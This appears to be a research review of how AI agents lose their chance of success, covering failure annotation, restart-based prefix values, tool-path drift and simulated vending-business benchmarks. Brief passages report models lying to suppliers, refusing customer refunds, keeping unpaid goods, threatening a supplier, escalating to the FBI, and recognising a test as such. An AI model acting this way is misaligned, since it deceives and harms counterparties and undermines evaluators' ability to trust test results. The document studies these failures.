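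In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents used it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For instance, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so the problem came back.

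Claude annotated the runs in this study, with a separate copy of the model reading each one. No people labelled the same runs under the same protocol, but Wang and colleagues compared Claude's choices with existing human labels for 88 runs. The two agreed exactly in 40 runs and to within one step in 52. Their tasks differed slightly, since Claude looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, while the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented it.

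The protocol required one main fault per run, so the study can't show how many runs had no main fault. It also allowed a second, independent fault, which Claude recorded in 34 of the 95 failed runs. In those runs, more than a third of the total, correcting the main fault alone might not have prevented the failure. The runs provide almost no evidence about rare large errors, because in 92 of the 95 no action affected a shared or outside system.

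### Failure types and longer tasks

The errors that matter may also change as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by extending tasks in controlled ways, either adding necessary steps or joining several tasks. The study collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success fell sharply with length. In the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7% at the longest.

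The paper's detailed results break failures down by domain and model, not by task length, so they do not establish its claim that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen. Planning errors made up 95% of failures in the robot tasks and 37% in the operating-system tasks. Memory limits accounted for 18% of the GPT model's failures and 2% of Claude's. These differences are large enough that a change in the mix of domains or models could look like an effect of length.

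A language model assigned the failure types. On 40 runs, it agreed with one human expert (kappa 0.84) more than two experts agreed with each other (0.61). It classified only 0.1% of operating-system failures, and no failures elsewhere, as accumulations of earlier errors. In contrast, the judge that Rahman and colleagues used classified 61% of the mistakes in the last third of a run as consequences of earlier ones.

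The gap between the two studies more likely comes from what the annotators labeled than from differences between the agents. In one study they labeled why the whole run failed, and in the other they labeled where each wrong step came from. A run in which the agent acts on an outdated file list and then makes a bad plan could count as a planning failure in the first study and as a chain of errors in the second. Neither percentage measures how much of the loss comes from accumulation.

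### Labels made in hindsight

Many of the software and computer-use labels in TRAVERSE come from an earlier dataset in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators could see the correct solution, and they worked back step by step from the failed test at the end of a run to the earliest decision that led to the error. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised these labels under their own rule, which considers only what the agent knew at the time, but the labels may still reflect some hindsight.

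Li and colleagues also selected runs with "clear failure cascades" for their benchmark. This suits a test of whether a program can trace errors, but it includes too many error cascades and too few gradual failures to show how common each is. If Rahman and colleagues used runs from this selection, their 43% may underestimate how often runs fail without a turning point.

Tracing backwards from a failure can also identify the wrong cause. In 25 of the 58 hand-built runs in one of the collections that Wang and colleagues used, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of these runs. That agent may well have made a mistake, but the labels don't record that the software produced the final answer. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the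 raw logs for the crash, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

An accurate label identifies a mistake but doesn't measure how much it reduced the agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task, makes a clear mistake and then has no chance. An annotator will rightly mark the mistake, but the agent already had a 90% chance of failing before it took that step. If another agent starts with a 90% chance of success and loses two percentage points at each of 45 steps until it has no chance, an annotator may find nothing wrong with any of them.

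Annotators' labels are good evidence of what agents overlook, which false beliefs they act on and whether they ignore warnings. They are much weaker evidence of whether the chance of success fell gradually or in large drops, because measuring how it changed from step to step requires running the agent again from different points in the same run.

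## Restarting and rerunning agents to see where success was lost

If researchers can rebuild the exact state an agent was in after a given step, they can restart the agent from there many times and count how often it succeeds. Repeating this at many points in a failed run shows where the agent's chance of success fell. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. In about two thirds of the failures they examined, the loss was spread out, and no single step accounted for half of it.

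Their main agent ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and had at most 100 steps per task. To rebuild a state, the team started a fresh copy of the task's software environment and replayed the agent's recorded commands, checking after each one that the output and the changed files matched the record. If anything differed, they discarded the run. About three quarters of the runs passed. Most of the others contained commands that print something different each time, such as random tokens.

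The agent then received its history up to that step and continued with its remaining steps. Random sampling made each continuation different, and a continuation succeeded if it passed the task's own tests. The share that succeeded is an estimate of what Shen and colleagues call the prefix value, V<sub>t</sub>, which is the agent's probability of success after the first t steps of this run. V<sub>0</sub> is its ordinary success rate on the task, and in a failed run the value ends at 0.

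The team first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Where the value seemed to fall sharply, they tested the steps in between and added continuations, up to 32 on each side of the largest drop. Analyzing a failed run took 331 continuations on average.

### Cliffs and erosion

The loss at step t is the drop Δ<sub>t</sub> = V<sub>t−1</sub> − V<sub>t</sub>. In a failed run the drops add up to V<sub>0</sub>, with any recoveries counted as negative. The concentration of the loss is the largest drop as a share of all the positive drops:

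C = max Δ<sub>t</sub> / Σ Δ<sub>t</sub>, where the sum includes only positive drops.

A failure is a cliff if C is at least 0.5 and erosion otherwise. Here are two made-up runs of five steps.

| Chance of success after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 60% | 55% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Erosion | 60% | 45% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |

In the first run, step 3 costs 40 of the 60 percentage points. In the second, no step costs more than 15.

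Measured values also rise and fall by chance, and each chance fall would add to the sum of drops, so almost any failure would look like erosion. Shen and colleagues therefore fit a curve that can only stay level or fall, and calculate C from that curve. The fit hides real recoveries, but the team found clear ones in only two runs.

One of the clearest cliffs occurred when an agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it decided the cause was in a different part of the code and ran a harmless search for it, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the chance of success eroded instead. The agent succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations after step 5, then pursued a mistaken idea about which function was at fault, and its chances declined over the next twenty steps.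 When it applied its fix at step 34, its chance of success had been below 15% for six steps.

### Results for two agents

Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a smaller and weaker model from the same family.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all 150 tasks | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosions | 30 | 40 |
| Typical position of the largest drop | 28% of the way through | 27% of the way through |
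| Continuations that ran out of steps | 31% | 58% |

In 35 of the main agent's 47 failures, the largest drop came no later than its first edit to the code. The agent was only reading at 81% of these decisive steps, which is close to the 75% of all its steps that were reads. But only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, so the agent usually went wrong in interpreting what it read, before it had changed anything.

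The split between cliffs and erosions depends heavily on the cut-off. Four of the 17 cliffs have a concentration of exactly 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.6 there would be 11 cliffs, and with 0.4 about 23. In four of the cliffs, the agent started with a chance of success of 12% or less, so it had little to lose. Without using a cut-off, we can add up the largest drop from each of the 47 runs. Together these drops account for about 41% of the total lost chance of success, so single steps matter a great deal even though most failures count as erosion.

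The method may also miss some cliffs. On artificial curves with known shapes, it classified 21% of simple cliffs as erosion and 1% of erosions as cliffs. If the error rates are the same on real runs, the true number of cliffs could be about 21 instead of 17.

Another problem is that the agent has fewer steps left at each later restart, so a slow agent's chance of success can decline even if it makes no mistakes. This decline looks like erosion. Of the 18 runs in which the main agent had used all its steps, 13 were classified as erosion, compared with 17 of the other 29. When the team restored the full 100 steps at every restart in ten runs, the classification changed in two and the largest drop moved later in four. The largest drop moved later in all ten of the weaker agent's runs. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which applies a similar method to a robot-control model, leaves out late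 points of no return for the same reason.

The 47 runs also come from only 18 tasks, all of them software repairs. The main agent attempted each of the 150 tasks eight times, and the team studied failures only on tasks the agent had solved between two and six times.

And as with any gradual loss, erosion alone doesn't prove that the agent has a persistent bias.

### Labels compared with chances of success

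Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in each failed run, using the instructions Rahman and colleagues wrote for their judges. The team then reran the agent from just before and just after each labelled step. For 66% of the 162 labels, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at that step. Only seven labels marked the step with the largest drop, while 43 came after the run was practically lost. A human annotator did not clearly do better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human labels the team could test.

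Some of these labels may have marked real losses that were too small to detect. The team usually ran 16 continuations on each side of a label. If a step lowered the chance of success from 30% to 20%, a test of that size would show no drop about a third of the time.

A label can also mark a real mistake that the agent nearly always makes. If a coding agent never checks whether other code uses a function before changing it, a judge may rightly call this a mistake. But the agent would have done the same in almost every continuation, so its measured chance of success is already low before the step and barely drops after it. The prefix value reflects the agent's usual behaviour, while the judge compares the action with good practice. Such a label can be useless for deciding when to restart but still point to a persistent fault.

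These measurements also test Rahman and colleagues' view that runs in which annotators find no mistake fail gradually. In the new data, the human annotator found no mistake in 2 of 10 cliffs and 5 of 20 erosions, about the same rate. The four judges answered "no mistake" more often for cliffs (22%) than for erosions (9%). The samples are small, but they give no reason to think that a failure without an identifiable mistake was gradual.

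### Gains from restarting

Restarting an agent is worthwhile when a new run, with the steps that remain, is more likely to succeed than the current one. Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the first step at which a new run's chance of success is at least ten percentage points higher, and they found such a point in 30 of the 47 failures. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that the agent never abandons a run that would have succeeded.

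Restarting at a judge's label would instead lower the success rate by three to eight points. The labels often come too late to leave enough steps for another attempt. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting at those labels would discard good work.

The team then actually restarted the agent, eight times from each of the 30 restart points. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 cases, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything, so restarting and continuing were the same thing. Any predicted gain in these cases could only come from chance differences between two estimates of the same success rate. New runs succeeded 26% of the time in these cases and continuations 27%. The gain came from the other 17 cases, where new runs succeeded 49% of the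 time and continuations 25%.

Restarting can roughly double an agent's chances of success once it has gone wrong, at least on tasks it can sometimes solve. But finding the moment it went wrong with this method takes hundreds of continuations per run, so the method is useful for studying failures but impractical for a company's daily use.

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) applies a similar method to 83 failed computer-use runs, running five continuations from each chosen step. Its main measure is whether at least one of the five succeeds. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each continuation would pass that test about two times in three, so the measure shows whether recovery is possible more than how likely it is.

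### Successful and failed runs of the same task

Researchers can also look for the point of failure without restarting agents, by comparing a model's successful and failed runs on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) does this with logs from Toolathlon, a benchmark introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) that has 108 office and technical tasks across 32 applications. Lee's data cover 22 models with three runs per task. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task, 286 always succeeded, 1,485 always failed and 515 had mixed outcomes.

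Lee argues that agents fail on the mixed tasks because they gradually drift from a "canonical path", the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. If the path has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5.

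On the mixed tasks, adherence averaged 0.644 in successful runs and 0.585 in failed ones. Lee also compared the runs at several points in the 454 combinations that allowed it.

| Share of run completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of successful runs in adherence | −0.002 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

The lead is too small to distinguish from chance until the 75% mark, and more than half of it appears in the last quarter. Lee concludes that no single early mistake decides the outcome and that agents fail by gradually leaving the path.

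Both sides of the comparison use the same model and task, so differences in the model's ability or the task's difficulty can't produce the gap. But an early misunderstanding could lead the agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. Lee concedes that the data cannot exclude a hidden cause of this kind.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because finishing a task often requires particular tools. In Lee's detailed example, two runs were identical for five steps. The successful run then finished, while the other fetched a web page, made 32 more calls off the path and never wrote the required file. The failed run's adherence was low partly because it never called the tool that writes files, but not writing the file was the failure itself. It also split from the successful run at a single step, about a sixth of the way through, which hardly looks like gradual drift.

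A late gap in tool use doesn't rule out an early mistake, either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 coding runs and found that repeated attempts typically diverge within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, patched the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Both searches used the same tool, so a measure based on tool names would have shown no difference.

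*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* likewise traces 60% of the differences between repeated runs to the first two steps. Most early differences are probably harmless changes in wording or order, and only restarts can show which ones matter. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, the largest loss typically came 28% of the way through. Lee's measure shows almost no gap at that stage of the Toolathlon runs.

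Lee's other main evidence is the drift coefficient, the 22.7-point rise in the chance of another departure right after a call off the path. Unlike the pooled error rates from annotated runs, this estimate compares calls within the same run, so it doesn't simply reflect some runs being worse than others. But the effect is nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7). If each call depends only on the one before, the effect would also fade quickly, to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three, and one departure would cause only 0.3 further departures on average. Some clustering is natural anyway, since an agent that opens an unusual application will normally make several calls to it.

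Lee projects that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as a successful one, and that doing so would make it succeed. But an ordinary restart just produces another run, and runs on the mixed tasks succeeded 49% of the time overall, which suggests a gain of about four points rather than nine.

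An experiment that changes the agent's path could settle the causal question. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes everything after it and checks whether the agent now succeeds. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes several related methods. Lee proposes a similar test, in which some runs would continue unchanged from the 75% point and others would be steered back to the usual tools. Until someone runs such a test, we know from the Toolathlon data that failed runs end up using less typical tools, but not whether gradual drift made them fail.

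### Errors that every run shares

Both methods compare an agent with itself, so neither can detect a bias that affects all its runs equally. For prefix values, this follows from the definition. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) after t steps, and its chance of success afterwards is V<sub>t</sub>(a), then

V<sub>t</sub> = Σ π(a)·V<sub>t</sub>(a).

The value before a step is the average over everything the agent might do next, including its usual mistakes. Suppose that at step 10 an agent makes a fatal choice in 90% of runs, and that the right choice would guarantee success. Its chance of success is 10% before the fatal choice and 0% after it, so the measured drop is only 10 points, although the right choice would have raised its chance to 100%. If the agent makes the fatal choice every time, its chance is 0% from the start and there is no drop to measure.

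Drops in prefix value can be misleading, as with the purchasing agent that overpays by $0.50 an order, with noise of $5. If a run of 1,000 orders fails when the total overpayment exceeds $500, about half of all runs will fail. Without the bias, fewer than one in a thousand would, so the bias is responsible for nearly every failure. But the prefix value falls only when the agent overpays by more than its usual $0.50. A failed run would typically look like erosion, and all the measured drops would come from noise.

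Errors of this kind could be common, because most failures fall outside what these studies compare. Shen and colleagues' main agent failed in 380 of 1,200 runs, and 280 of those failures were on tasks it solved at most once in eight attempts. Only 84 were on tasks the team considered for study. On Toolathlon, 65% of model-task pairs failed every time, and these pairs account for 85% of all failed runs. In scientific coding, *ScienceIDE* (2026) found that 28% of pairs had both successes and failures within three attempts, while the rest had only one or the other.

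An agent may fail every time because it can't do the task or because it is biased towards the same wrong approach. It may also be unlucky, since an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail three times in a row about half the time. Lack of ability probably explains much of the Toolathlon figure, which is an average over strong and weak models. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 92% of the tasks on every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 38% on the benchmark's leaderboard in *The Tool Decathlon* in March 2026. Better models could also have fewer biases, though, so this trend doesn't show whether the failures came from lack of ability or from bias.

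Some direct evidence of repeated errors comes from *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), in which four models answered 200 research questions ten times each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of errors came on questions where it followed nearly the same steps each time and usually got the answer wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was 25%. Like averaging, taking the majority answer from three runs did little to correct such errors, and it improved accuracy by at most two points. Some of these errors came from the grading, since on the hardest questions about 30% of the answers consistently marked wrong were right but spelled differently from the reference.

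A smaller study of coding agents suggests the same thing. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran three models five times on each of ten tasks, and attributes 71% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures to making the same wrong assumption in every run of a task. The model succeeded in 58% of its 50 runs, so this is about 15 of 21 failures, which could all come from just three tasks.

Lee's canonical path comes from other model families, so it does contain an outside reference. Adherence averaged 0.525 on tasks that a model always failed and 0.585 in the failed runs on mixed tasks. A bias common to all of one model's runs could contribute to that difference, and so could harder tasks. But the main analysis removes both effects by comparing each model only with its own runs on the same task.

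## Simulated businesses scored in money

Simulated businesses let researchers run another strategy in the same market and see how much more it earns than the agent. This comparison can reveal mistakes the agent always makes, which don't show up when it is compared only with itself. Profit also measures small and large errors in the same unit. Every fifty-cent overpayment and every lost deposit reduces it, even if the run doesn't fail at any particular step. In an interview with Latent Space, the founders of Andon Labs, which builds such tests, argued that scores in money don't saturate as other benchmark scores do.

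But very different losses can produce the same total. A shortfall of $5,000 could come from ten thousand overpayments of fifty cents or from one payment to a fraudster. To tell them apart, researchers need several runs of the same business, detailed accounts, or a way to replay a run with one decision changed.

### Derailed runs in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It searched for wholesalers, ordered by email and told a second agent when to restock the machine and what prices to set. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, with unsold stock valued at its purchase price.

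Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average over five runs, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.

Only three of Sonnet's five runs made money. Given its overall average and its worst result, those three must have ended with an average of about $3,370, so the two failed runs lowered the overall average by about a third.

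Most breakdowns began with the same misunderstanding. An email gave an order's delivery date, and the agent asked for the machine to be restocked that morning. This failed because the goods often arrived later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for bigger explanations. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began typing its commands in the wrong format and could do nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action and shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second.

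Like the purchasing agent's misreading of case prices, many of these seemingly random breakdowns had a consistent trigger. A tester could cause them by scheduling deliveries for the afternoon. Limited memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns. Across nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day its sales stopped.

Persistent losses also occurred. GPT-4o mini sold 473 items on average, compared with the person's 344, but finished with only $582. Backlund and Petersson attribute this partly to underpricing, though three of its five runs also failed early.

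### The gap in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, change the terms of an offer or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock isn't counted.

The following scores come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, its September post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and a November report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

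| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best model earns about a quarter of that.

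The spread between runs limits how much of this gap breakdowns can explain. The leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra's average over five runs as $15,515 ± $1,074. If one of those runs had collapsed and ended with the original $500, the ± figure would have been at least $3,300, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The same calculation rules out a complete collapse in any run by the other nine models in the September top ten, though a model that often collapses is unlikely to reach the top ten.

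Given the spread across the five runs, Astra's best run cannot have ended above about $20,300, which is almost $43,000 below the human estimate. About nine tenths of the gap between Astra's average and that estimate would therefore remain even if every run had matched the best one. The human estimate is uncertain, and it may assume more knowledge of the market than an agent could gain in a year.

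Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year. This makes it less likely that a loss that occurs in every run comes from a recurring breakdown, such as the agent slowing down every autumn. The top models also tend to buy at good prices, because they either negotiate persistently or find better suppliers.

Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the opposite. According to 新智元's summary of a post by Andon Labs, it placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. If it spent $12,000 on stock over the year, it overpaid by about $3,400, which is half the difference between its score and Gemini 4 Carbon's. If it spent $24,000, overpayment could explain the whole difference.

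Such a loss builds up in small amounts, but a single poor decision can cause all of it. An agent that settles on an expensive supplier in January overpays on every order until December. Fable 5.2 also recognised the test, remembered details of the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, so it might be less cautious in a business it believed to be real. Andon Labs attributes the low score only partly to unwillingness to take risks.

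A higher balance doesn't always reflect better management, because harming others doesn't lower the score and may raise it. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and that Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and refused to refund customers.

### Twenty machines and a simple rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulation, provides the clearest evidence of losses without breakdowns. It put each agent in charge of 20 vending machines in factories, universities, housing blocks, offices and commercial sites for 180 days. The agent started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. Orders took three days to reach a shared warehouse, and sending staff to a machine cost 35 yuan per day. The agent also paid rent on every item in the warehouse and a fine of 1,000 yuan for each expired item it sold. The researchers based demand on six months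 of sales records from real machines but had to assume how customers respond to price.

The score is net assets,

cash + Σ (unit cost × number of unexpired units),

where the sum runs over all products. Buying stock therefore doesn't change the score by itself. The agent gains by selling above cost and loses through fees, fines and waste.

Shi and colleagues compared five models against a fixed rule built from standard inventory-control methods. The rule estimates demand from the last 30 days and sets stock targets that balance lost sales against storage and spoilage. It refills machines weekly and finds prices through small trials. It uses only information available to the agents.

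| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs | Average shelf fill | Stock wasted | Profit lost through pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 34.1 | 89% | 0.60% | 30.2 |
| Simple rule | 211.0 | – | 65% | 0.17% | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 16.7 | 61% | 0.27% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 27.2 | 82% | 1.85% | 4.2 |
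| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 11.3 | 32% | 0.16% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 42% | 0.60% | 3.3 |

All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, but none of the 12 runs by the other models did. A few disastrous runs therefore can't explain why those models did worse than the rule. Even if every run had matched the same model's best run, at least half of each model's gap to the rule would have remained.

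Small daily losses are enough to produce gaps of this size. Kimi K3, the weakest model, ended 119,000 yuan behind the rule. Over 20 machines and 180 days, that is 33 yuan per machine per day, slightly less than the cost of one visit.

The accounts suggest that the models had different biases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept too little stock in its machines, which were completely empty on 25% of machine-days even though it had suitable products in the warehouse. Judged only on waste or pricing, it would have ranked best of the five. DeepSeek's machines were almost never empty, but it wasted the most stock and spent much of its extra profit on storage and visits.

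GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest profit and by far the worst prices. Its pricing loss of 30 yuan per machine per day would add up to nearly 109,000 yuan over the run, more than its lead over the rule. This total is a rough guide, because Shi and colleagues calculated the loss with the stock and product range held fixed, while better prices would also have changed how quickly the stock sold. The measure doesn't show whether the prices were too high or too low, so it can't establish a tilt on its own.

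Some of the logs show an agent repeating the same needless action. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, including products that sold nothing in that period. It ordered 80 more units of one of these unsold products when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Storing the new units cost only 2.40 yuan a day, but storing the existing ones cost 65.

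DeepSeek visited a campus machine on two consecutive days. The machine had earned 5.14 yuan between the visits, and the agent paid 35 yuan to add four items. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. After the simulator rejected the requests, the agent corrected the error by sending the three units to one machine, but five days later it made the same four impossible requests.

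These examples make persistent errors a plausible explanation for the gaps. But Shi and colleagues present the examples as illustrations, and did not measure how common such errors were or how much the agents would have earned without them.

It is also unclear whether the agents got worse with time. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. This could be drift, but weather, holidays and stock left over from earlier decisions also differed between the two periods.

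All the runs used the same simulated world and random seed. The rule's results varied by only about 1% across three seeds, but the agents might be more sensitive to the seed. The design also limits the damage a large error can do. An agent's cash can fall below zero without ending the run or incurring interest, so AutoVend has no equivalent of the frozen bank account that stops a purchasing agent's remaining orders.

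Twelve runs are too few to rule out rare disasters. If 20% of runs ended in collapse, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing none in twelve. AutoVend is good evidence that four models lost money steadily in this business, but weak evidence about how much rare large errors would cost over hundreds of runs.

### Late recoveries, fading routines and bankruptcies

A final balance also conceals when the money was lost. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AHABENCH*, therefore recorded profit every day in another simulated vending business. If p(d) is the total profit by the end of day d, its average over the year is

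A = (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(365)) / 365.

If a business earns the same amount every day, its cumulative profit averaged over all the days is about half its final profit. A much lower average means that the money came late. The results below are means over five runs of a version without unexpected incidents. Other models have since outperformed the ones tested.

| | Final profit | Average over the year | Daily earnings, first 90 days | Daily earnings, last 90 days |
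|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | $12.80 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | $5.69 | $7.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | $5.89 | $2.86 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | −$3.34 | $2.83 |

ByteDance's Doubao model repeatedly bought or tried to stock products that were too big for the machine's small slots. In three runs, it eventually found products that fit and recovered. In the other two it went bankrupt, which in this simulation means losing $500. The three runs that recovered must have made an average of about $1,160. The outcome of the same repeated mistake therefore depended on whether the model corrected it before its money ran out.

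By contrast, Kimi K2.6 waited more and stocked less as the year went on, and its earnings fell by half. This looks like drift, but if Kimi had earned as much per day in the last 90 days as in the first 90, it would have made only about $270 more, or 14% of its final profit.

In a harder version, agents also faced refund demands, phishing emails, broken machines and late deliveries. GPT-5.4 still completed all five years, but its profit fell from $2,643 to $338. Gemini 3.1 Pro's profit fell from $5,530 to $2,433. These differences show how much money the incidents cost, but not how much of the loss was avoidable, since even a perfect manager would have to pay some refunds.

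DeepSeek v3.2 went bankrupt in all five runs of this version, after 128 days on average. Tencent's Hy3 Preview made an average profit of $1,555, the fourth highest of ten models, but completed the full year in only one of five runs. The other four ended early because it went 20 days without placing a successful order. Hy3 would fail four of five runs on a pass-or-fail score, but it ranks above GPT-5.4, which completed every run, on average profit. Neither score alone shows that Hy3 ran a profitable business and then stopped ordering.

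### Orders that are too large or too small

Inventory problems are useful for measuring a tilt, because some of them have exact solutions. In the simplest, a seller orders stock once, before knowing the demand. If a missed sale costs u and an unsold item costs v, the seller should choose the quantity q for which

P(demand ≤ q) = u/(u + v).

Suppose demand for a snack is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. If a missed sale costs $3 and an unsold item costs $1, the ratio is 0.75 and the best order is about 113 units. For a drink with the same demand but the two costs reversed, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is about 87 units.

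An agent that orders the average demand will buy 100 snacks and 100 drinks. This habit resembles the pull-to-centre effect described in research on human buyers. The agent orders 13 snacks too few and 13 drinks too many, so its total is right, but each order costs about $6.50 more than necessary on average. An investigator will find the bias only by separating high-margin products from low-margin ones.

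Several benchmarks apply references of this kind to language models. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) compares such environments and describes AIM-Bench, which examines decision biases in AI inventory managers. AIM-Bench records how far each order deviates from a reference calculated afterwards, along with the resulting costs. InventoryBench instead compares the overall rewards of language models, conventional algorithms and combinations of the two. Its demand and delivery times are generated in advance, so differences in luck don't distort the comparison. Overall rewards show how much an approach loses, but the deviations of individual orders are needed to tell whether it orders too much or too little.

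But a reference calculated with hindsight can mislead. In hindsight, the best snack order is the number customers turned out to want, which averages 100. A perfect buyer who orders 113 therefore appears to order 13 too many, and the agent that always orders 100 appears unbiased. A reference for measuring bias in judgement has to use only what the agent could have known.

Wodecki and colleagues' own simulator, a small electronics factory, includes references of both kinds. One of their examples shows why a measure of service can't replace a measure of money. The factory had to deliver 40 monitors over ten periods, despite an interruption in the chip supply that was known in advance. Two planning programs, neither a language model, delivered all 40 on time, but one made a profit of 1,766 and the other 1,732. The second earned about 2% less because it bought and stored more material than necessary,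 which a customer would not have noticed.

The two measures can rank managers differently. Wodecki and colleagues also let a team of three agents, all using GPT-6.1 Terra, run a larger factory for 52 periods during a chip shortage. In one run, the agents delivered 18% of orders on time and a planning program delivered 37%, but the agents made about 24,000 more in profit. A second run with the same settings and events ended 187,000 behind the program. With a spread this wide, one run is very weak evidence of which manager is better.

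### Dividing a loss between tilt, noise and rare errors

Shi and colleagues cite Business Arena as a benchmark that attributes gains and losses to actions. In it, an agent runs an online shop that sells abroad. They also cite RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket with ageing stock, late deliveries and limited cash. Such simulations record enough detail for researchers to work out how much each cause contributed to a loss, if they can also replay the simulations.

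Suppose that after each of the agent's actions, researchers restart the business and let a fixed rule, such as the one in AutoVend, manage the rest of the run. Let W<sub>t</sub> be the final wealth when the rule takes over after the agent's t-th action. W<sub>0</sub> is then what the rule would have earned alone, and W<sub>T</sub> is what the agent earned. The agent's total shortfall is

W<sub>0</sub> − W<sub>T</sub> = (W<sub>0</sub> − W<sub>1</sub>) + (W<sub>1</sub> − W<sub>2</sub>) + … + (W<sub>T−1</sub> − W<sub>T</sub>).

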